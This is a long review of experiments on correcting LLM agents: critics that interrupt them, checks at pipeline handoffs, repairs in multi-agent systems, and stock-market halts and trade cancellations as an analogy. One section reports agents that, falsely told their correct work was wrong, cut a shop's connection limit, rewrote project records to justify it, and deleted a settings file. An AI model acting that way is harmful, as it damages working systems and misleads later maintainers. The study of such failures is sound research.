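Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without intervention. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failing tasks that succeed with the intervention. The disruption rate *d* is the share of tasks succeeding without the intervention that fail with it. The intervention gains *p* · *r* of all tasks and loses (1 − *p*) · *d*, so

change in success = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

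The gains and losses are equal when *p* · *r* = (1 − *p*) · *d*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even failure rate:

*p* = *d* / (*r* + *d*)

Interventions help if the agent fails more often than this and do harm if it fails less often.

Before the full ALFWorld test, the researchers ran a 50-task pilot with Qwen and found a failure rate of *p* = 0.89, a recovery rate of *r* = 0.12 and a disruption rate of *d* = 0.56. Interventions should help because the failure rate is above the break-even rate of 0.56 / 0.68, or about 0.82. Out of 1,000 such tasks, 890 would fail without intervention, and the intervention would rescue about 107 of them. It would also spoil about 62 of the 110 that would have succeeded, for a net gain of 45 tasks, or 4.5 percentage points. Although the disruption rate is more than four times the recovery rate, recoveries outnumber disruptions because eight times as many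 tasks would fail as succeed without intervention.

With actions undone, the method gained 4.7 points in the pilot but at most 2.1 in the full test. Small sample sizes may explain some of the gap. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs in which 16 succeeded without intervention and 9 of those 16 failed with it. If so, the 56% disruption rate is based on only 16 runs.

Interventions can also do harm when *d* is much lower. In one pass through the 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly on its own. With interventions, it lost 11 of those and gained 7 of the other 42. Here *d* is 19% and *r* is 17%, so the break-even failure rate is 53%. Qwen's failure rate without interventions was only 42%, so the interventions left it with four fewer correct answers.

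When *p*, *r* and *d* all come from the same runs, the formula has to match the measured change. It makes a prediction only when the rates are estimated on one set of tasks, as in the pilot, and applied to another. The two examples suggest that the tasks need to be similar, since the same agent's disruption rate was 56% in a simulated house and 19% on factual questions.

### How agents lost right answers

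Almost all the harm came from interventions at steps 0 and 1, the first two steps of a run. On every HotPotQA question that the interventions spoiled, the agent alone had answered correctly by then. For example, one question asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Qwen immediately gave the right answer, "gweilo". After three interventions it returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling, which counted as wrong.

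One intervention often led to another. Asked which star of the TV series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, so the agent started a search, which the critic also flagged. This continued until the agent ran out of steps without answering. In the same pass through HotPotQA, 78 of the 100 questions triggered all three permitted interventions. For MiniMax, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, which accounts for much of its collapse.

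In these cases, the harm came from the critic correcting an agent that was right. They are good evidence that a false alarm can set off more false alarms, but they don't show that a valid correction does the same.

The agents also reacted differently to interventions, and the number they received can't explain most of the difference. When the critic was not adjusted for overconfidence, GLM received 2.50 interventions per task and MiniMax received 2.78. When those interventions undid actions on HotPotQA, GLM's success rate did not change, while MiniMax's fell by 26 points. Vasudev and colleagues partly attribute MiniMax's losses to the number of interventions it received, because the adjustment cut GLM's interventions by 71% and MiniMax's by only 3%.

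One possible remedy is to leave the first few steps alone. When the system could undo actions only after step 5, Qwen scored 53% on HotPotQA, closer to its unassisted 57% than with most of the alternatives. The same restriction removed the benefit on ALFWorld, where Qwen succeeded 4.3% of the time when the system undid actions and 5.8% when it gave warnings, compared with 5.8% alone. Early interventions seem to have caused both the harm on HotPotQA and the gains on ALFWorld.

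### Random timing, perfect timing and a second try

To test how much the critic's timing mattered, the researchers also intervened at random while Qwen worked on HotPotQA. Qwen's success rate was 48.3% when they undid a random 20% of steps and 41.7% when they undid half. It was 49.0% when they intervened at random as often as the critic did, and 51.0% when the critic chose the steps. The same critic setting scored 54.7% in the main experiment, so the true gap between the critic and random timing is uncertain. All of these rates were below the 57.0% that Qwen achieved alone.

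They then calculated what a perfect critic could achieve by intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, and compared this with running each task twice and keeping the better result.

| Agent on HotPotQA | Alone | Perfect critic | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

A perfect critic intervenes only in failing runs, so it causes no disruptions and its gain is the failure rate *p* times the recovery rate *r*. Dividing the gain by *p* gives recovery rates of about 18% for Qwen, 16% for GLM and 11% for MiniMax, so more than four fifths of the failing runs still failed after the intervention.

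A second run adds to the score only when the first one failed, so the last column shows that starting again rescued more failing tasks than intervening did. Benefiting from a second run requires recognising the better result, which is difficult. In a small exploratory test, using the critic's scores to choose between runs raised GLM's success rate by 1.5 points and lowered Qwen's by 2.6.

The last column also shows how much an agent's results vary when nobody intervenes. For Qwen, about 11 questions in 100 failed in one run and succeeded in another, so some of the 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions counted earlier are probably due to chance. Chance does not plausibly explain MiniMax's loss of 25 points or more.

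### When the signal is always right

The critic's warnings indicated only that something might be wrong, and they were sometimes mistaken. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested feedback that was always accurate. They gave five LLMs 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning, told each model whether its first answer was correct without revealing the right option, and asked it to answer again.

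A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3% of its mistakes. Llama-3.1-405B fixed 16.8% and Mistral-Large 17.1%, so both would have done better by guessing. GPT-4o matched chance at 33.4%, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet (37.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (41.3%) did better than chance. When the signal confirmed a right answer, the models kept it 97% to 99.9% of the time.

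With so few disruptions, even a low recovery rate produced a net gain, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.5%. But an agent that learns its output is wrong still has to find the right one, and often it can't. This limits any correction that undoes a step or attaches a general warning, however accurate the checker is. Replacing a wrong forecast of 1,200 with the correct 1,000 avoids the problem, because the forecaster doesn't have to try again.

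These five models date from 2024 and early 2025. Tao and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, but only by asking them to reconsider their answers without any signal. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.1 points for GPT-5.2.

### Newer agents and more specific advice

Vasudev and colleagues chose simple interventions, and they acknowledge that more targeted ones might disrupt less. Their critic was small, although a version with 23 times as many parameters predicted failure no better. The agents were older models, and all ran in the same software framework. Replacing the standard warning with a longer explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its unassisted rate, but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

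More recent work has had better results. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, took 1,864 recorded runs by agents built on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. They intervened separately at every step before the last, using four kinds of message, and let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 reruns. The messages, which were more specific than a warning, were a request to reflect on progress, feedback from a critic that had checked the work, the next action chosen by a stronger model, and a diagnosis based on the agent's past failures, with suggested next actions.

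All four kinds of intervention still did harm when the agent was already succeeding. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered the average success rate by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Intervening once in every run lowered Qwen's success rate by 9.9 points on AppWorld but raised it from 52.5% to 69.0% on ALFWorld.

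Li and colleagues then used the reruns to train a program that decides whether and where to intervene, and set a limit on the share of successful runs it should disturb. The program raised the score in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and operating mode, by 7.8 points on average. The gains ranged from about 1 point on AppWorld to 26 on ALFWorld, both with Qwen. Removing the limit reduced the gain in nine of the 12 combinations.

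Interventions often helped most at a different step from the one with the error. In the AppWorld runs that an intervention could rescue, the first step judged wrong tended to come in the last third of the run, while the most helpful interventions came in the middle. Intervening at a step judged wrong also helped less than intervening at one judged right. A program trained to find errors was therefore worse at choosing where to intervene than one trained on what happened after each intervention.

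*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) also trains a small critic on results. The critic writes advice partway through a task and is rewarded only if the agent then succeeds. Advice from a critic trained with one agent model also improved three others. The low limit on improvement therefore seems to come from generic interventions, not from mid-run correction as such. Training on results requires a lot of data, since Li and colleagues need reruns for each benchmark, agent and type of message.

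### Agents falsely told that their work was wrong

The disruptions in these experiments came from intervening in runs that were going well. Mao and colleagues studied a stronger version of this problem, the false accusations described earlier. In 172 of their 365 tasks, the agent inherited the work from an earlier session. In the other 193, it first did and checked the work itself. The accusation didn't specify a remedy, so the agent itself chose to make any damaging change. The researchers then ran a fixed set of later events, such as customer payments, on what the agent left, and counted a run as damaged if any event failed.

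All the models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and the worst model in 60.06%. The rate across all models was about 37%. Agents damaged 39% of the work they had done themselves and 35% of the work they had inherited, so having just checked the work did not stop them from damaging it. The source of the accusation mattered more. Agents damaged the work in 54% of runs when the accusation was part of the project's standing notes, but in only 12% when it came from doubts in their own earlier notes.

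Every accusation was false, so an agent that ignored all corrections would have scored perfectly. A low damage rate therefore does not show that a model can tell a valid correction from a false one.

In several cases, one mistaken repair led to others. In one, a shop's checkout system could open up to 64 connections at once. That limit had been set after a limit of five caused 286 false out-of-stock messages and demand reached nearly 60 connections. A teammate told Claude Opus 5 that a budget rule, which the agent could not see, allowed only eight. The agent at first refused to change the limit without a source. When the teammate repeated the claim and named a document, it cut the limit to eight, confirmed that the new setting worked, and rewrote the project's records to fit the supposed rule. About 85% of the later events then failed. Claude Sonnet 5 received the same messages but kept the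 limit at 64 and recorded the claim as unresolved.

In another task, an earlier cleanup had correctly removed seven machine-generated files, but a message claimed that auditors needed them. GPT-5.6 Sol restored all seven, deleted the settings file that kept such files out of the project, and repeated its checks until everything matched the state before the cleanup. Because that state was the wrong target, the checks made the mistake more thorough.

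The researchers designed one group of tasks so that one repair could lead to another. For example, an agent that wrongly deleted a reminder for an event could then announce that the event was cancelled. Agents did damage in 36.5% of runs in this group, almost the same as the overall rate. That figure includes runs with any kind of damage, so it does not show how often a first repair led to a second.

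Rewritten records could also mislead other agents. After Claude Opus 5 finished, anyone who opened the checkout project would have found a limit of eight and a written justification for it. Claude Opus 5 had seen the evidence for a limit of 64 and overruled it, but the next agent might have no reason to question the change.

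## Experiments on corrections passed between LLM agents

A correction helps a pipeline only if the agents downstream use it. Suppose a checker changes the forecast from 1,200 to 1,000 before the purchaser reads it. The purchaser might order 1,000 units, but it might also order 1,200 because the surrounding text still supports that figure, or delete the wrong number and send an order with no quantity.

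In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and sorted their failures into 14 types, a scheme they call MAST. The types fall into three groups: poor specification of tasks and roles, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of results. Some of the coordination failures, such as ignoring another agent's input or withholding information that another agent needs, could stop a correction from taking effect. But MAST describes failures in ordinary runs, and researchers have to supply a correction to find out what agents do with it.

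### Checking figures at every handoff

Singh and Pawar's pipeline for financial reports has four agents. A researcher copies figures from a company's filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a 300- to 500-word report, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each later agent sees only the previous agent's output, so only the researcher sees the filings. Singh and Pawar used 140 questions about real companies and planted two or three false figures per question in the researcher's output, 346 in total. False dollar amounts differed from the true ones by 15% to 40%.

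The researchers ran the pipeline without checks, with one check after the reviewer, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. The check was a simple program that compared figures with reference values, allowing a difference of up to 2%. At a handoff, it marked a false figure as refuted and added an instruction for the next agent to use the right one.

| | No checks | One check at the end | A check at every handoff |
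|---|---|---|---|
| False figures surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks at handoffs removed far more false figures than the check at the end, but the experiment did not compare early corrections with late ones. The end check could only detect errors, because no later agent could act on its findings. The 58.4% is therefore best read as a second measurement of the uncorrected pipeline.

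Singh and Pawar also followed each planted figure across the different versions of the pipeline, which comes close to a paired run. Of the 210 false figures that survived without checks, 163 disappeared in the version with checks at the handoffs. Of the 136 that did not survive without checks, nine survived with them. (The paper appears to swap its labels for the 163 and the nine, since only this reading fits its survival rates.) The agents' wording varies from run to run, so the checks did not necessarily cause those nine to survive.

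The next table follows the false figures from one agent to the next.

| Text written by | False figures present, no checks | False figures present, with checks | Flagged by the check that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% | 75.4% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% | 51.7% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% | No check follows |

The first check flagged 75.4% of the false figures, and all three together flagged 76.9%, so Singh and Pawar advise putting a check at the first handoff before any other. The last check flagged only 10.7% of the 346 planted figures, but much of the drop came from three quarters of them already being gone from the writer's text. Of the false figures still present at each stage, the last check flagged roughly 43%, compared with 74% for the second and 78% for the first. Later checks were weaker, but Singh and Pawar overstate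 the difficulty when they explain the 10.7% by arguing that a false number is almost impossible to recover once a writer has worked it into prose.

The analyst also often kept figures that the first check had refuted. The check flagged 75.4% of the false figures, but 70.2% of all the false figures still appeared in the analyst's text. Even if these included every unflagged figure, they must also have included about 60% of the flagged ones. Singh and Pawar counted matching numbers, so their results don't distinguish between an analyst that relied on a false figure and one that mentioned it only to say that it was wrong. In both cases, the writer received text containing the false figure.

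### Missing numbers and the quality rating

87 of the 266 interventions left a number missing, as when the purchaser strikes out 1,200 and leaves the quantity blank. Singh and Pawar attribute this to the agents not following the instruction attached to the number. The checks were almost never at fault, since only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value.

The false-alarm rate was that low because the program had the reference values to compare against. A company that already had the right figures would have little need for an agent to find them. The set-up is still useful for studying side effects. Almost every correction was valid, so a bad checker can't explain the gaps.

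Singh and Pawar suggest inserting the correct value directly into the next agent's input instead of relying on a note about it, but they did not test this. They also did not test passing figures between agents in fixed fields, which would keep a number from getting lost in prose.

Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality rating, 3.93 against 4.44 for the end check, mainly to these gaps. But the evaluator did not know the true figures and rated only internal consistency. A report built on a false figure can be consistent, just as the uncorrected forecast of 1,200 agreed with the order, the budget and the report to management. A report with a missing number looks worse even if everything left in it is true. Singh and Pawar expect that a rating that also covered accuracy would favour the corrected reports. This seems likely, since 96 of the 140 were free of false figures, compared with 28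 for the end check, but nobody has measured it.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. The end check could not change a report, so its reports should have scored about the same as those from the pipeline with no checks, but they scored 0.28 points higher. The corrected reports scored only 0.23 points lower than those from the pipeline with no checks, a smaller difference than the one between the two uncorrected sets. The gaps are a real side effect because the researchers counted them directly, but the ratings are weak evidence of how much the gaps harmed the reports.

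### Replacing the conclusion of a message

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* reports a September 2026 study of a single handoff. An upstream agent answers a question and sends its answer and reasoning to a second agent. The second agent also has its own evidence, such as the relevant passages or a database description, and gives the final answer. The researchers ran the second agent with and without the message on five benchmarks, with each of five models as the receiver, for 25 combinations. They counted the receiver as able to answer a question alone if it was right in at least two of three runs with only the evidence.

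In 297 of the 2,667 such cases across the 25 combinations (11.1%), the receiver gave a wrong answer once it saw the message. The share was 32% in the worst combination. Nearly all of these losses occurred when the upstream answer was wrong. In 77 of the 82 losses the researchers examined closely, the receiver had copied the specific wrong answer in the message. Some receivers cited the right evidence before giving the other agent's answer.

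To test the effect of changing a message, the researchers then rewrote its conclusion but kept the cited evidence and the step-by-step format. Changing a wrong conclusion to the right one raised accuracy in all 11 combinations, and changing a right conclusion to a wrong one lowered it in all 11. A correction that replaces an upstream answer therefore tends to affect the next agent whether or not the correction is right, and the receiver's own evidence offers only limited protection against a mistaken one.

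Partial rewrites were less reliable. When the researchers changed only the final answer and one sentence stating it, the effect was statistically clear in four of nine combinations. A checker that changes a forecast to 1,000 but leaves a paragraph explaining why demand will reach 1,200 may have the same problem.

The researchers tried several ways to make receivers less dependent on the message. Relabelling it as unverified tool output or removing the sender made no detectable difference on the benchmark with enough data to tell. Instructing the receiver to prioritize the evidence did not help either, and neither did letting it answer before reading the message. An agent that has already reached the right answer can therefore still abandon it after reading a mistaken correction.

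On questions that required a database query, one receiver lost 17 right answers when its second attempt included the message, but only two without it, so asking the agent to think again does not fully explain the losses. This comparison separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of interrupting an agent, which was not always possible in the experiments on single agents.

Details also mattered when the researchers tried to repair wrong answers. A general warning that the upstream draft might be wrong produced small gains. Pointing to the error's location produced the largest gains, and pointing to the wrong location produced none. These results show the most that such a message could achieve, because the researchers already knew where the errors were, while a real checker would have to find them first.

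### Blocking a wrong message

A checker can withhold a doubtful message instead of rewriting it. Hiding the message raised the receiver's accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, when the upstream answer was wrong, but lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points when the upstream answer was right.

This is the same trade-off as between recovery and disruption in a lone agent, now at a handoff. On the database questions, blocking a wrong message gained 10.9 points on average and blocking a right one cost 20.7. Blocking therefore pays only if the share of blocked messages that are wrong is above

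20.7 / (10.9 + 20.7) ≈ 66%.

On a set of questions that combine facts from several articles, the gain was only 1.7 points and the break-even share was 94%. The 94% is uncertain because it depends on 16 wrong upstream answers.

Even a checker that blocks only wrong answers can make the pipeline worse. In one test, the upstream agent, Kimi K2.6, answered 87 questions wrong, but its messages still raised the receiver's accuracy on those questions by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The messages lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the receiver could answer alone and raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. Kimi had often looked up the right facts and then drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Among the 22 questions where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning 86% of the time.

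A perfect error detector would have flagged all 87 answers, but blocking them would have lowered the receiver's accuracy. This is one of the clearest experimental examples of a justified intervention causing harm downstream. The harm came from removing useful work along with the mistakes, so changing the conclusions but keeping the facts might have avoided it.

It is unclear how often blocking wrong messages does harm. When GPT-4o mini was the upstream agent on the database questions, its 92 wrong messages turned 11 right answers wrong and corrected no wrong ones, so blocking them would have done no harm. All of these tests gave the receiving agent complete evidence and asked for short, checkable answers. An agent with incomplete evidence would probably need the upstream message more, so blocking it would probably do more harm.

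### Agents that correct one another

Agents rarely repair one another's mistakes unprompted, though in principle they could clean up after a correction themselves. For example, a budgeter that receives a corrected forecast and an old order might notice that they don't match. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) used an LLM to find local errors, which did not decide a run's outcome by themselves, and found 3,044 of them in 1,828 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. The agent that made the error fixed it or worked around it in 34.6% of cases. A managing agent redirected the work in 9.8%, and another ordinary agent repaired the error in only 1.4%. In 17.6% of cases, the error remained in the later work.

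Agents that review one another's answers can abandon correct ones. In ChatEval, three agents acting as experts in mathematics, logic and critical thinking take turns for two rounds, and then a fourth extracts the final answer. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the mathematics expert's first answer with ChatEval's final answer on 371 arithmetic word problems from a single run.

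| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 314 | 36 |
| Wrong | 6 | 15 |

The share of right answers fell from 94.3% to 86.3% after the discussion. Wrong answers were more likely to become right (29%) than right answers were to become wrong (10%), but the expert had started with 350 right answers and only 21 wrong ones. At those rates, accuracy would have stayed the same if about 26% of first answers had been wrong, but fewer than 6% were.

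The agents were discussing problems among themselves with no correction from outside, and nobody had identified an error before the other agents spoke, so the 36 losses can't be used to estimate how often corrections do harm. In at least one case, the discussion didn't cause the loss. The problem described 14 pieces of fruit, of which somebody ate two. The mathematics expert and the last agent to speak both answered 12, but the final output was 10. As with the missing figures in Singh and Pawar's reports, the right number reached a later agent and then got lost. Fu and colleagues examined only selected examples, so it is unclear how many of the 36 losses happened this way.

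### Repairing a step and rerunning the rest

When one error causes another, fixing the first should remove the second. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) tested this on recorded runs that contained two errors in sequence, such as a badly formatted output followed by a failure to handle the context. GPT-4o rewrote the step with the earlier error. If a second call to GPT-4o confirmed that the error was gone, the researchers continued the run from the repaired step, and GPT-4o judged what happened to the later error.

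| Later error after the repair | Live reruns (294 trials) | Simulated reruns (about 340 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Disappeared | 57.5% | 23% |
| Could not be judged | 9.9% | 70% |
| Any other result | 32.6% | 7% |

The last row combines unchanged errors with errors that came earlier or later, or became milder or worse. The paper does not give a separate figure for unchanged errors.

In the live reruns, o3-mini, the model that had produced the original runs, continued from the repaired step, so the later steps show how that model responded to the repair. The simulated reruns used recorded conversations between several agents that the researchers could not restart, so GPT-4o wrote what the agents might have done next. Its continuations often left it unclear whether the later error would have come back, which explains the 70%. Even the clear verdicts were based on GPT-4o's guess about how other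 agents would behave, and GPT-4o had also written the repair and was judging the result. Unfortunately, the evidence from conversations between agents is this weaker kind.

The live reruns have limits too. To isolate the effect on the agent's reasoning, Hou and colleagues made every tool return the same output as in the original run. If the repaired step would have led to a different search, the agent still saw the old search results. They also compared each rerun only with the original recording and did not rerun the unrepaired step. LLM agents vary between runs, so some of the later errors might have disappeared even without the repair.

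Huang and colleagues made that comparison using 50 successful and 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of system and benchmark. They restored each run to the point of a local error and continued it twice, once with the original step and once with a replacement written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| System and benchmark | Successes kept, no repair | Successes kept, with repair | Failures rescued, no repair | Failures rescued, with repair |
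|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, MMLU | 100.0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 96.3% | 96.7% | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 98.0% | 91.7% | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 82.0% | 78.0% | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 89.3% | 90.5% | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 36.7% | 40.4% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 40.2% | 39.2% | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The unrepaired reruns greatly change the interpretation of the results. On the mathematics problems in GSMPlus, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded on a second attempt without a repair. With Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, 63.3% of the successful runs failed when the researchers continued them again from the middle without a repair. Anyone who compared the repaired runs only with the originals would have blamed the repairs for nearly all of those failures.

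Repairs clearly helped in the first four rows, rescuing 23 to 46 percentage points more failing runs than rerunning alone. In the other three, the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the repairs, and it is probably stronger than the agents' models, which included GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-27B. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from better ideas it added while removing mistakes.

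### Harm to work that was already right

The two columns on successful runs come closest to measuring the harm that corrections do in a multi-agent system. Repairs lowered the share of successful runs that stayed successful by an average of one percentage point across the seven rows. The largest drop was 6.3 points, for MetaGPT, a system that imitates the roles in a software company. That is about three of its 50 successful runs, and the paper gives no margin of error. Even if the drop is real, repairs would still help MetaGPT overall if more than about 12% of its runs failed, because they rescued so many of the failures.

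These losses are much smaller than those Vasudev and colleagues found when they interrupted lone agents. One possible reason is that the repairs replaced a specific faulty step, whereas the critic only told the agent to try again or be careful. The repairs also targeted errors that an LLM had found with access to the whole run. However, when two people reviewed 73 of those errors, both accepted only 64, so some repairs probably changed correct steps. The results do not separate the harm done by those repairs from the harm done by valid ones.

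Huang and colleagues also recorded only whether the whole task succeeded. If a repair caused a downstream agent to make a new mistake, their results would not show it when a later agent fixed the mistake or when it did not affect the final answer. On a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, much of the intermediate work can be wrong without changing the system's answer. In a company, the intermediate outputs could be orders and budgets that matter in themselves.

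Nobody has counted, agent by agent, how often a valid correction turns a right downstream output into a wrong one. Singh and Pawar planted false figures for every question, so their checks never ran on a report that was right to begin with, and they tracked the planted figures instead of the true ones around them. Hou and colleagues chose runs that already contained a particular later error and examined only that error, so a new mistake of another kind would not have counted. To measure this, researchers would need to record what every downstream agent produces with and without the correction, repeat both versions enough times to allow for chance, and check the outputs that were right without the correction.

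In all of these experiments, the correction arrived before the next agent started, or the researchers reran everything after the corrected step. None covered a correction made to an upstream output after the later agents had finished, with their old work left in place, as when the forecast drops to 1,000 but the budget stays at $12,000. Retinraj's tests with revised facts come closest, but there the facts had changed and no agent had made a mistake.

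## Stock-market incidents in which a halt or a reversal spread trouble

In stock markets, corrections can arrive after others have already acted. An exchange can cancel a trade hours after the buyer has resold the shares. It can also halt trading in one security while programs elsewhere still need that security's price.

Trading programs depend on one another because they use other prices to set their own. An investor can bet on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, by buying the companies' shares, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds those shares, or a futures contract called the E-Mini, whose value follows the index. The largest such ETF in 2010 was SPY. The prices of all three should move together, and traders called arbitrageurs profit from any gap by buying whichever is cheaper and selling whichever is more expensive. Market makers, firms that continuously offer both to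 buy and to sell, also set their prices based on related ones. These programs affect one another in both directions, so a disturbance in one market can spread to the others and come back.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report.

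At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell about 900 in the next. The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments and avoid holding much. They soon began passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale by the same company, which took price and time into account, had needed more than five hours for its first 75,000 contracts.

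Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the share market by buying the cheap E-Mini futures and selling SPY or individual shares. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 p.m., the E-Mini lost more than 5% and SPY more than 6%. By then, offers to buy the E-Mini had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level.

A badly designed selling program and the ordinary reactions of other traders caused the cascade. Nobody had corrected anything by this point, so the cascade is evidence of how errors spread uncorrected. The two corrections that followed were a pause in futures trading at 2:45:28 and the cancellation of the most extreme trades after the market closed.

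### The five-second pause

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, had a rule that automatically stopped trading when waiting orders were about to push the price too far. According to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), head of the exchange's parent company, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, and SPY followed.

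The selling program provides some evidence that the pause helped. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose, so the original seller stopping can't explain the recovery. The pause gave buyers time to place orders. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets, though as the owner of the exchange it had an interest in presenting the pause favorably. The more independent Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee reached the same view in *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), which credited the pause with an immediate rebound in the futures price. All of this rests on the order of events, and buyers might have returned without a pause once the price had fallen far enough.

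The pause did not protect individual shares. At about 2:45 p.m., many market makers' programs stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Their managers had to decide whether to resume without knowing if the prices were real or came from faulty data. Some firms offered to trade fewer shares or at worse prices, and a significant number left the market. With few buyers left, some orders to sell at any price met only placeholder offers to buy, some at a penny a share, that market makers had posted to satisfy a rule. Most securities returned to normal prices by about 3:00 p.m.

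The investigators attributed these stops to the earlier fall in prices, so there is no reason to blame the five-second pause. Nobody had found an error in the programs that stopped, so the stops were not strictly corrections. But they show how blocking can do harm when many parts of a system block at once. Each firm had a good reason to stop and check, but other traders relied on those firms to buy.

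A halt in only one market can also push trouble into others. In the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Minutes of June 22, 2010 Meeting* (2010), Edward Joyce, president of an options exchange, warned that closing only some markets would just shift the pressure to those still open. Joseph Mecane of the New York Stock Exchange said that his exchange's method of slowing trade had worked reasonably well, but that such methods are only truly effective if other trading venues observe them too. But Craig Donohue, CME's chief executive, pointed out that a halt across all markets on May 6 could have cut traders off from the buyers still active in futures and made the fall broader.

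### Cancelled trades

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all of them. These trades were a small part of the total, since more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price.

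Cancelling a trade at an absurd price can hurt a buyer who has already made a second trade that depends on it. Suppose a share costs $40 at 2:40 p.m. A few minutes later, a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 on one exchange and sells them at $20 on another. The exchanges cancel the purchase because it was 62.5% below the 2:40 price, but let the sale stand because it was only 50% below. The trader now has to deliver 1,000 shares it doesn't own, and the price is back at $40.

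| | Both trades stand | Exchanges cancel the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Original purchase at $15 | −$15,000 | $0 |
| Sale at $20 | +$20,000 | +$20,000 |
| Replacement purchase at $40 | $0 | −$40,000 |
| Result | +$5,000 | −$20,000 |

As with the stale budget in the pipeline example, the exchanges corrected one transaction but left in place another that made sense only alongside it. Traders who used futures to hedge (take an opposite position to limit their risk) faced the same problem when an exchange cancelled the share trade but not the futures trade.

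The investigators did not report how much money traders lost this way, but they found that the prospect of cancellation affected behaviour during the crash. Market makers deciding whether to resume trading considered the risk that exchanges would cancel some of their trades and leave them with one side of a position. Nobody had yet announced the 60% threshold, so a firm thinking of buying at a very low price could not know whether the purchase would stand. The prospect of a correction after the close may therefore have discouraged the buyers who could have stopped the fall at 2:50. How much it did so is unknown, since the same firms also worried about bad data, their own loss limits and whether their systems could handle the volume.

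Rules announced in advance reduce this uncertainty. In September 2010, the SEC approved more objective standards for cancelling trades. The exchange ICE Futures had already published a price range within which it would never cancel a trade. It also rejected orders priced unreasonably far from the market before they could execute. This check works like a gate in a pipeline, because blocking a mispriced order avoids a later cancellation that could leave a trader with only one side of a hedge.

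### August 24, 2015

After the flash crash, US exchanges began halting trading in individual securities. At first, a price change of 10% within five minutes stopped trading for at least five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee supported these halts but criticized the rule because a single mistaken trade could trigger a halt, the rule did not prevent that trade, and trading stayed closed even if buyers returned at once. The committee preferred limit up/limit down, which first blocks trades outside a moving price band and halts trading only if nobody soon offers to trade within the band.

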